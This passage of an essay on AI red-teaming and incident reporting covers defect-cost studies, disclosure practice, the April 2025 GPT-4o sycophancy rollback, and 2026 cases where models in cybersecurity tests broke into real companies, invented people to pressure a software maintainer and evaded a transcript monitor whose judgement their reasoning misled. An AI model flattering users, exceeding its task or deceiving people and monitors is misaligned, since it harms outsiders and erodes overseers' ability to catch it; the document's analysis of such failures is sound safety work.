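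Other writers were less careful. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, repeated an estimate of 50 to 200 times from a 1988 article that Boehm co-wrote, though he called it a rough average. Many web pages show a chart with a hundredfold increase and credit it to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), from the software engineering newsletter Computer Things, Laurent Bossavit searched thoroughly for the study behind the chart and concluded that there wasn't one. *Pressman Ratios*, an online entry on the chart's origins, describes the institute as a corporate training programme that did no research.

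Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the citations and found that nearly all of them led to Boehm's textbook or related work. One published table listed nine sources for the effect, but only the textbook used data from real projects. The researchers then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had timed their work and recorded the stages at which each mistake arose and was removed.

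The table shows the median working time per mistake, including the time to find it and to check the repair.

| Where the mistake arose | Removed early | Removed late | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in unit testing | 3 times |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in system testing | 1.8 times |
| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 14 minutes, in acceptance testing | 1.3 times |
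| Code | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance testing | 1.6 times |

Only the increase for planning mistakes was statistically significant. The slowest repairs did not become vastly slower in later phases either. For requirements mistakes, 90% of repairs took at most 42 minutes in the first review and at most 126 minutes in system testing.

Menzies and colleagues reported finding no evidence of the effect. That conclusion is fair for a hundredfold increase, but less so for a moderate one. The late figure is higher in every row above, and repair times varied so much that a real doubling could easily have missed statistical significance.

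Their way of counting, if anything, favoured the old rule. They divided all the time developers spent on a stage by the number of mistakes removed there, so a slow test that found few mistakes made late repairs look more time-consuming. Even so, they found nothing close to a hundredfold increase.

The projects were fairly easy, though. Half of them had six people or fewer and lasted about two months or less. All used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews that might keep late repairs easy. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method, as they disclose in the paper. About a quarter of the repairs only changed documentation, and nobody recorded how serious each mistake was. The data also stop at delivery, while Boehm and Basili's figure was for problems repaired after delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had reported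 huge increases before delivery too, so the data should have shown some sign of them.

Derek Jones, who analyses software engineering data, got a result somewhere in between. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, he plotted about 7,000 repairs from a single safety-critical project. Repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of stages between making a mistake and detecting it. If a mistake detected one stage later takes ten minutes to repair, one detected four stages later takes about 20, and one detected nine stages later about 30. His data come from the same repository that Menzies and his co-authors used, so this isn't independent confirmation. The project's team was also unusually careful. According to *The CESAW dataset* (2021), it let through fewer than about one mistake per thousand lines of code.

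Jones also points out that finding a mistake early takes effort, sometimes more than finding it late. People who won't read a requirements document may be happy to try a working program. Similarly, a red-teamer could study the plans for the hospital's assistant for a week without thinking of the 10:40 slot, then run into the leak within an hour of using the assistant.

Averages can also hide the repairs that matter most. If a team repairs 99 mistakes in ten minutes each and one in six weeks, its median and 90th percentile repair times are both still ten minutes. Computer Things cites an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the repairs that took six days or more tended to involve unacceptable overall performance or features that interfered with one another. Computer Things tentatively concludes that design flaws do cost more when found late. The weather system's backdoor would fit this pattern.

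The managers in China were worried about delaying the launch, which none of these figures measures. A repair that takes an engineer 24 minutes can still delay a launch by a week if the product has to go through testing and an app store's review again. AI systems also don't follow the old curve neatly, because rewriting a chatbot's instructions takes about as long after launch as before it. The hundredfold figure comes from large projects of the 1970s, before systems like these existed, so it shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

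### What a study would have to compare

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on the same sources of data but introduced safety measures at different points, such as from the beginning or after 20% or 60% of the training text. When the models generated text in the usual way, starting after 20% or 60% often gave the safest results. When the researchers used a method that steers the model away from harmful text as it writes, starting at the beginning worked best. The experiment varied the timing of safety training, not of red-teaming, so it can't settle the argument about late tests. It does show that starting safety measures earlier doesn't always make a model safer.

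Suppose a group of companies is building many customer-service chatbots like the retailer's. Researchers randomly choose half of the products to get 20 days of testers' time for red-teaming in the last two weeks before launch. The other half get ten days during design and the first prototype, and ten in the last two weeks. The total has to be equal because otherwise the early group might do better just from having more testing. The testers should also be equally experienced.

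To separate the effect of timing from that of authority, the researchers could randomly split each group again. The red team could delay the launch by itself for half of the products, and the product's managers would decide for the rest. If early testing leads to more repairs even where managers decide, Ren and colleagues are right about timing. If the red team's authority makes a large difference and the schedule makes hardly any, companies should care more about whether the red team can delay a launch than about when it starts testing.

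The researchers would need to test what operators know as well as count repaired flaws. Three months after launch, they could run a drill with whoever is on duty, perhaps simulating a fault in which the bot invents a returns policy for customers who write in Polish. The drill would test whether staff notice the fault, can tell which customers it has affected, and know how to switch off refunds on a Sunday. The researchers should also record the hours spent on repairs and the length of any delay, which would finally give a cost figure for AI.

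Such a study would need to be large. Suppose staff fail the drill for 50% of the products with late testing and 30% of those with early testing. The researchers would need about 90 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing several employees on the same product would help only a little, because they probably had the same training. The researchers would need many more products to find out whether the effect of timing depends on the red team's authority.

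Few companies have 180 comparable chatbots, and outsiders can't easily recruit the ones that do. As *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* points out, industry red-teaming is often confidential. A smaller version would be much easier to arrange. A company that already plans to start its tests earlier could randomly choose which products switch first, then run the same drill on every product before the rest switch.

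## How findings reach the people who can act on them

Support staff could fail such a drill even if a red team had found the fault months earlier, because someone still has to tell them about it. The tester who finds a fault usually can't repair it, and the engineer who repairs it may never speak to the people who run the system on weekends.

### From a tester's note to the support desk

Suppose ten days before launch, one of the retailer's testers asks the chatbot in Polish whether she can return boots after 45 days. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the bot tells her she has 60. She records her exact messages, the reply, the date, the model version and the bot's standing instructions. If she wrote only "wrong about returns in Polish", an engineer might ask the question in English, get the right answer and close the report.

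Security teams have established practices for reporting flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. Under the policy, a report typically gives the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, the steps to reproduce the flaw. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report before it goes out.

Next, the retailer's engineer has to reproduce the fault. If the bot invents the 60 days in one conversation out of five, an engineer who tries three times has a 51% chance of seeing nothing wrong, so the tester should record how often it happened to her. The engineer also needs to find out what triggers the fault, which may occur only for orders that are more than 30 days old. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), OpenAI pays extra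 for high-quality bug bounty reports and says that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and see when someone could exploit it.

Somebody then has to judge how serious the fault is. An engineer might file it as a translation error, but the customer service manager knows that 200 people a month ask about returns in Polish. The bot would therefore make about 40 false promises a month, and some of those customers would post their boots back.

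Testers can underrate a finding at first, so low-rated findings are worth keeping where other testers can look through them. US CAISI initially dismissed its two findings in ChatGPT Agent, but according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the attack it eventually built on them worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. If CAISI had dropped the matter after its first rating, OpenAI might not have heard about the attack.

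The finding also needs an owner. The retailer's engineers can change the bot's instructions, only the developer can improve the model's Polish, and a manager has to decide whether the shop will honour the 60 days. Each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it, unless one named person has a deadline. A manager who wants the launch to go ahead can also leave the finding without an owner, which attracts less attention than ordering a red team to stop.

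Suppose the engineers make the bot copy the returns rules from the shop's website instead of writing its own version. The tester then repeats her messages with variations, and somebody adds them to the tests that run whenever the supplier changes the model. If she was a contractor who has left and nobody saved her messages, the retest may cover only English. The engineers must install the fix in the live bot as well as the test copy.

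At this point the engineers may mark the finding as closed, even though no one has told the support desk. Its staff need to know which customers may have received the wrong answer, what to tell someone who has the 60-day promise in writing, and how to switch off refunds if the fault returns. Customers who received the wrong answer need a correction. If the repair isn't ready by launch, telling the support desk matters even more, because staff could take over the Polish conversations themselves.

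If each of the six steps after the tester's note succeeds 90% of the time, only about 53% of findings will reach the support desk. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track findings, rank them by risk, repair them and check that the repairs cause no new problems. Otherwise, they argue, red-teaming is "a performative exercise". The support desk also needs to be told about the findings, a step their list leaves out.

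### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) what had gone wrong.

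Before the launch, OpenAI ran its automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Experienced staff also chatted with the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". The automated results generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

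OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a vague feeling, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

These chats weren't strictly red-teaming, which OpenAI reserved for its most advanced models and risky new products. But a red-teamer may also have a hunch that good scores seem to contradict.

The scores were weak evidence against the testers' hunch. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the automated results provided almost no information about it. The A/B test relied partly on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of clicks. People often enjoy agreement, so a more flattering model would probably score well. Users may have liked the same change that made the testers uneasy.

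The testers had also given the company little to work with, because an engineer can't reproduce a complaint that a model seems "slightly off". But someone could have turned that impression into a test, perhaps by sending both versions 200 messages from people with reckless plans and counting how often each version praised the plan. OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it hadn't made their work part of its launch checks.

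A hunch deserves more weight if testers are rarely uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An uneasy tester would then be right about 17% of the time. That is too low to justify cancelling the update, but it is more than three times the usual risk and probably justifies a few days of extra testing. OpenAI hasn't published the real rates, and a post-mortem naturally describes a case in which the testers were right.

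Even a clear report of flattery might not have stopped the launch. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress. The hospital's testers could cite a written rule when they reported the leak, but OpenAI's testers had no such rule against a model being too agreeable. OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.

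OpenAI had finished releasing the model by Friday, April 25. It watched how people used the model over the next two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Testers had been uneasy before launch, but OpenAI acted only after a weekend of user feedback and internal monitoring.

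OpenAI gave users little warning of the update. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't actively announce it, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. Someone who noticed that ChatGPT had started to praise every idea might not have known that the model had changed. OpenAI now promises to explain known limitations even when it makes small updates to ChatGPT.

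### What outside testers may publish

An outside tester can tell the developer about a fault straight away, but telling anyone else may require permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. Under these contracts, testers must submit their research to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it. The contract terms are confidential, and so are the replies of an unreleased model, which a tester can't quote without permission.

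OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Both kinds of review are reasonable for a company that shares unreleased models, but reviewing for factual accuracy gives the company more room to dispute a report than checking for trade secrets would. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders rarely see the terms of such contracts, and that developers can heavily influence when an assessment appears and what it covers.

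In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the unusually high rate of cheating, METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before publication. The two organizations had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential material and not alter the conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review, and made no other changes that it considered a problem.

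The published report supports this to some extent, since it includes much that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out, such as the cheating. METR could also publish anything that depended only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on anything else, and METR warned readers not to treat the report as robust formal oversight. Readers also can't see reports that developers have blocked, so they can't tell from the published ones how often this happens.

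In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix findings before publication and could ask for redactions.

Apollo Research's November agreement allows it to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

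Apollo has less freedom with what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a say in whether Apollo can publish some of the most useful evidence.

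An employee who isn't on the approved list can approach Apollo. But Apollo must then involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee who fears a manager's reaction is unlikely to use that route.

Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This would bring findings to people with the power to delay a launch. A retailer that rents the model would still have to rely on the summary, and could miss faults that affect customers if the summary leaves them out.

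### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. The three and the company disagree about why they were fired.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which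 he denies. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for work, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

In their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

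OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that they had done so more than once and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never fired anyone for doing so. It hasn't published specifics, since it generally keeps employment matters private.

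The Hans India's later article *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* relays another publication's report that OpenAI's security officers found chats set to delete themselves on the researchers' phones. That setting doesn't show what anyone shared, so the report doesn't settle the dispute. The article also quotes Korbak as saying that the company objected to his contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

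The two accounts overlap more than either side's conclusion suggests. OpenAI could have fired Korbak partly over how he dealt with METR while believing it was punishing a breach of confidentiality rather than criticism. Whether the firing was fair depends on what he sent, through which channel and under what rules, which the public doesn't know. METR declined to comment. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they were judging largely by the company's earlier conduct.

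Employees who don't know which messages they can send to an evaluator may send none. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. The main evidence that its staff have become more cautious is the three researchers' own account, and nobody has measured the change.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four groups in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. The fear about restrictions is harder to dismiss, because the agreed access fell far short of what Altman had promised in September.

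### Reporting a flaw from outside

Many people find flaws outside any red-teaming exercise. A shopper who receives the invented returns policy will probably tell the support desk, where someone may apologise, accept the boots and close the chat. The engineers won't learn of the flaw unless the desk can send them the conversation.

Professional researchers have had similar trouble. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind compared AI with penetration testing, which has rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports his example of a flaw in a model that companies rent over the internet. The flaw affects the developer and every company that has built on the model, and it wasn't clear which of them a researcher should notify. For example, if a retailer and a hospital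 rent the same model and the researcher tells only the retailer, the hospital won't learn about the flaw.

Another speaker, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, presented a proposal called coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on how software companies handle security reports. It includes automated checks of reports and an adjudication process. Adjudication matters more for AI than for ordinary software because people may disagree about whether a reply is a flaw at all. For example, a developer can dispute a claim that an answer was biased much more easily than a report that a stranger has read its database.

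Researchers also worry about legal trouble. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that existing protections cover security testing, and that the law should explicitly protect people who test for problems such as discrimination and toxic output. Some companies offer their own protection, called a safe harbour. In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised not to take legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of the policy. In return, researchers had to report flaws promptly and keep the details secret until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

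That version offered no payment. By November 2026, a critical vulnerability in one of OpenAI's main products could earn a basic reward of up to $30,000, and Help Net Security reports a maximum of $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional one. Because these rewards are for security vulnerabilities, they give hackers a good reason to report a stolen password but don't obviously help a nurse who has noticed bad medical advice.

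### What a business learns about a model it rents

A business that builds on someone else's model learns about the model's faults mainly from documents such as system cards and release notes. These can be detailed, and some contain direct advice, like Anthropic's warning to its partners about where not to use Mythos Preview. But the developer tested its own version, with its own instructions and filters, so a retailer can read that the model rarely invents facts and still not know what its own bot will promise a customer in Polish.

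To act on a fault, the retailer needs to know which versions have it, what triggers it, and what to do until the developer fixes it. The retailer also needs notice before the developer changes the model, so it can repeat its tests. OpenAI's promise to explain known limitations covers updates to ChatGPT, but a retailer that rents a model directly needs the same information.

More documentation isn't always more useful. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI hasn't disclosed its five largest sources of licensed training data. Publishers and researchers would find that information useful, but a support desk would get more from a half-page list of known faults.

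Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or the users change. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply. The retailer could do the same with its notices. For example, the note about Polish returns might apply only until the supplier's next update, when someone would need to repeat the question about the boots.

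### Warning operators without helping attackers

A report that helps an operator defend a system may also help someone attack it. People who find flaws in ordinary software usually compromise by telling the maker privately and publishing later. OpenAI does this when it finds flaws in other people's software. It normally waits for the maker's consent before going public, but reserves the right to inform others without that consent in certain circumstances.

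The compromise works less well for AI because the wait for a fix may never end. Sinha and colleagues pointed out that many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. If a developer stays silent until it has a complete one, the businesses that rent the model may never hear about the problem, while attackers can find it on their own.

A developer can often warn users about a vulnerability without publishing the details needed to exploit it. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page can take over an AI agent that is logged in to the user's bank. Users need to know that they shouldn't let the agent browse unfamiliar sites while it is logged in. The engineers who repair the agent need the exact wording of the instruction, but users don't. The warning still hints at where to look, but an attacker would have to work out the attack.

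Private notices can leak. If a developer sends the recipe to 1,000 businesses, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. The developer should therefore assume that anything it sends to all its customers will become public, and leave the recipe out.

The most dangerous findings can reasonably be kept secret for longer. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, publishing either the prompt or the answer could help someone do it. Businesses that use the model may need to know that a safeguard failed and whether the developer has fixed it, but they don't need the transcript.

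Secrecy is much harder to justify when no attacker is involved. A warning in April 2025 that the new GPT-4o flattered people and encouraged rash decisions would have helped criminals very little, and users could have taken its praise less seriously. The same is true of most of the retailer's problem with Polish. If customers knew about the fault, a few might try to get a 60-day promise out of the bot, but support staff can't correct the promises the bot has already made unless they know about the fault too.

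## What operators turn out not to know

Suppose the retailer's chatbot pays out three times the usual amount in refunds on a Sunday afternoon. The employee on duty may not know that the bot makes up refund rules when customers write in Polish, or that it can still draw on an old payment account that everyone thinks somebody closed in the spring. She may assume the total reflects a busy weekend when in fact someone is exploiting the bot. Or she may work all of this out and still not know who can switch refunds off.

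Each of these gaps needs a different remedy. A red team can find out how the bot fails, and an engineer can find the old account by checking what the bot is connected to. But only a test that includes the staff can show whether they recognise an attack and know who has to act. Operators may also not know whom a system harms, but the vague answers about users that Ren and colleagues collected are weak evidence of this because they came mostly from testers.

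### What the system is connected to

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in seven test runs that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic, the operator in these cases, thought the connection was closed.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. They were built by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew that a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open.

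The false statement in the instructions probably made things worse. When the models reached real companies, they often treated those companies in their written reasoning as part of the exercise. The instructions also left out which systems were off limits, and in one exercise the made-up target had the same name as a real company.

Anthropic's routine checks didn't reveal any of this. The company started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. On July 23 it stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began to review 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents. The earliest was from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months.

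That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the four incidents again is some evidence that the wider search worked. A search that missed half of all such incidents would find all four only about 6% of the time. But one that missed a fifth would find all four about 41% of the time, so the search may still have missed another incident.

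Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a quote in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May, and one of them had the same name as the fictional target, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

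TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google heard about this from Irregular in late July, about two months after the event. The public heard in September. Google thought it didn't need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It said Gemini had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. This is reassuring about the model, but much less so about Google, which apparently got no alert from its own systems in May.

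Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from the others because OpenAI's agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. Some other press reports describe the incident as the same kind of mistake. A list of open connections would have warned Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found out afterwards that its models had been using an internal message board to help one another with tasks.

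Even METR, a specialist in testing, inadvertently exposed an access point that attackers used in May 2026 to try to reach its internal data, according to its security update (METR, 2026). The attempt failed. In a first scan of its own evaluations, METR also found no evidence that any AI agent had attacked an outsider.

All four Claude incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, and the one in January involved an early checkpoint, so late testing doesn't explain the open connection. Testing sooner would only have made the accident happen earlier. A shortage of security staff isn't a convincing explanation either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. The company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by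 outside partners.

The more likely cause is that two companies shared one test environment and neither checked the connection. Anthropic says it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to watch the model while it works.

It also recommends that operators write limits as instructions. If the operator is wrong about the connection, "You should not access the internet" still tells the model what to do, whereas "You do not have internet access" would mislead it. This takes no extra work, and a retailer could likewise tell its bot never to pay refunds above £50, instead of telling it that it can't.

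In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls such misconfigurations unacceptable and asks for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. A disclosure rule would have made the most difference in Google's case, because Google had decided on its own that the public didn't need to know.

### How the system fails

UK AISI deliberately gave its test an internet connection to see what a model could do with the resources of a human attacker. It didn't expect agents to use the connection to deceive real people.

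UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The maintainer refused to approve its code, and AISI has found no real harm.

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This gap arose partly because the institute's knowledge, which had been adequate for older models, went out of date, not because anyone tested too late. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, which may have pushed the agents towards forbidden ones.

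Anthropic's understanding of its own incidents changed a lot between July and September. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It accepted, based on the models' written reasoning, that they had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest model involved, an internal research model, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

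In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its researchers had shown the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the signs more obvious, the model more often wrote that the target might be real, but it carried on about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the model was on the public internet stopped the original attack.

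The research model may have stopped its attack by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of that incident. This makes Google's three cases harder to interpret too, because a model that stopped half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping in all three.

Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. The reruns also have weaknesses, because another AI model simulated the replies from outside systems and AI graders judged most of the results. But small grading errors wouldn't much affect a difference as large as 79% versus 1%. On September 10 the company corrected two smaller points. A harmful file that Mythos 5 had published was online for less than an hour, not 90 minutes, and the research model had got into only one neighbouring system, not several.

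Anyone who supervises the model could use the results of these experiments. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the limits of its task just before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. The incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a rule stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end.

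Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, an AI program that reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When it was shown only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. A person reading the same reasoning might conclude the same, though nobody has reported testing this.

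Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Once it built one, the failure was easy to produce. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The program running these exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. A tester could have found the problem in an afternoon if anyone had thought of the scenario, but might have missed it even with 20 days if nobody had.

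Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to accept that a task was blocked. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests. This was the one warning, and it was faint, because the difference was within the variation the company usually saw between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Repeating the alignment tests more times might have shown whether the small drop was real, so a longer testing window could have helped in this case.

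### Whether an attack is under way

The best evidence on whether operators notice an attack comes from tests of weapon systems. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon had run on such systems between 2012 and 2017. Test teams had tried to take control of systems, most of them late in development, and watched how the operators responded.

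In one test described in GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, the team imitated an attack by rebooting the system, which briefly put it out of action. The operators didn't suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Another team worked undetected for several weeks. A third went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy".

On one system the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Ignoring it was sensible. If an alarm goes off 200 times a day and a real attack happens once a year, an operator who ignores every warning is right 72,999 times out of 73,000. The alarm has to go off less often, because telling the operators to be more vigilant wouldn't change those odds.

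Several systems logged the testers' activity, but their operators had no routine for using the logs and didn't read them. One system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs. Similarly, Anthropic had transcripts of its models' break-ins but hadn't reviewed them.

GAO gives examples instead of rates, so we can't tell in what share of the tests operators noticed nothing. Spotting a human intruder in a weapon system also differs from noticing that an AI agent has gone beyond its task. But false alarms cause trouble in AI too. Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training exercises as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

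The 2026 incidents also give a rough idea of how long it takes AI operators to notice that something has gone wrong.

| Operator and model | When it happened | When the operator found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 30 |
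| Google, a Gemini model | May | late July | September |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | August 4 |

UK AISI noticed within three days because its security staff saw data leaving through an anonymity network. The alarm came from general monitoring of the whole institute, and AISI says that monitoring the test as it ran could have raised it sooner. The affected organisations did no better than the developers. When Anthropic contacted two of the three companies its models had entered, neither had noticed. The table probably makes operators in general look slower than they are, because incidents noticed quickly are less likely to be reported.

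GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't made the cybersecurity of weapons a priority until around 2014, and that adding security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in. That helps explain why the testers got in so easily, but not why the weapon operators hadn't read the logs, because a team could write a procedure for reading logs in a week, however old the system was.

The tests were also short, usually a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. According to the Pentagon's testing office, longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities. But a team can quickly discover that nobody reads the logs, so the length of the test matters less for finding this kind of gap than for finding hidden software flaws.

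GAO's March 2021 follow-up review found that weapons programmes were getting more cybersecurity assessments, but three of the five programmes it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The review dealt mainly with contracts, so it doesn't show whether operators had become better at recognising an attack.

### Who must respond

Operators can recognise an attack and still be unable to stop it or recover from it. In one weapons test, the operators spotted the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got round the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore their system. If that help comes from the manufacturer's office, a system attacked at night may be out of action until morning.

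The test teams assessed whether operators noticed an attack separately from how they responded to it. If the operators hadn't noticed an attack, the testers told them about it to see how they would respond.

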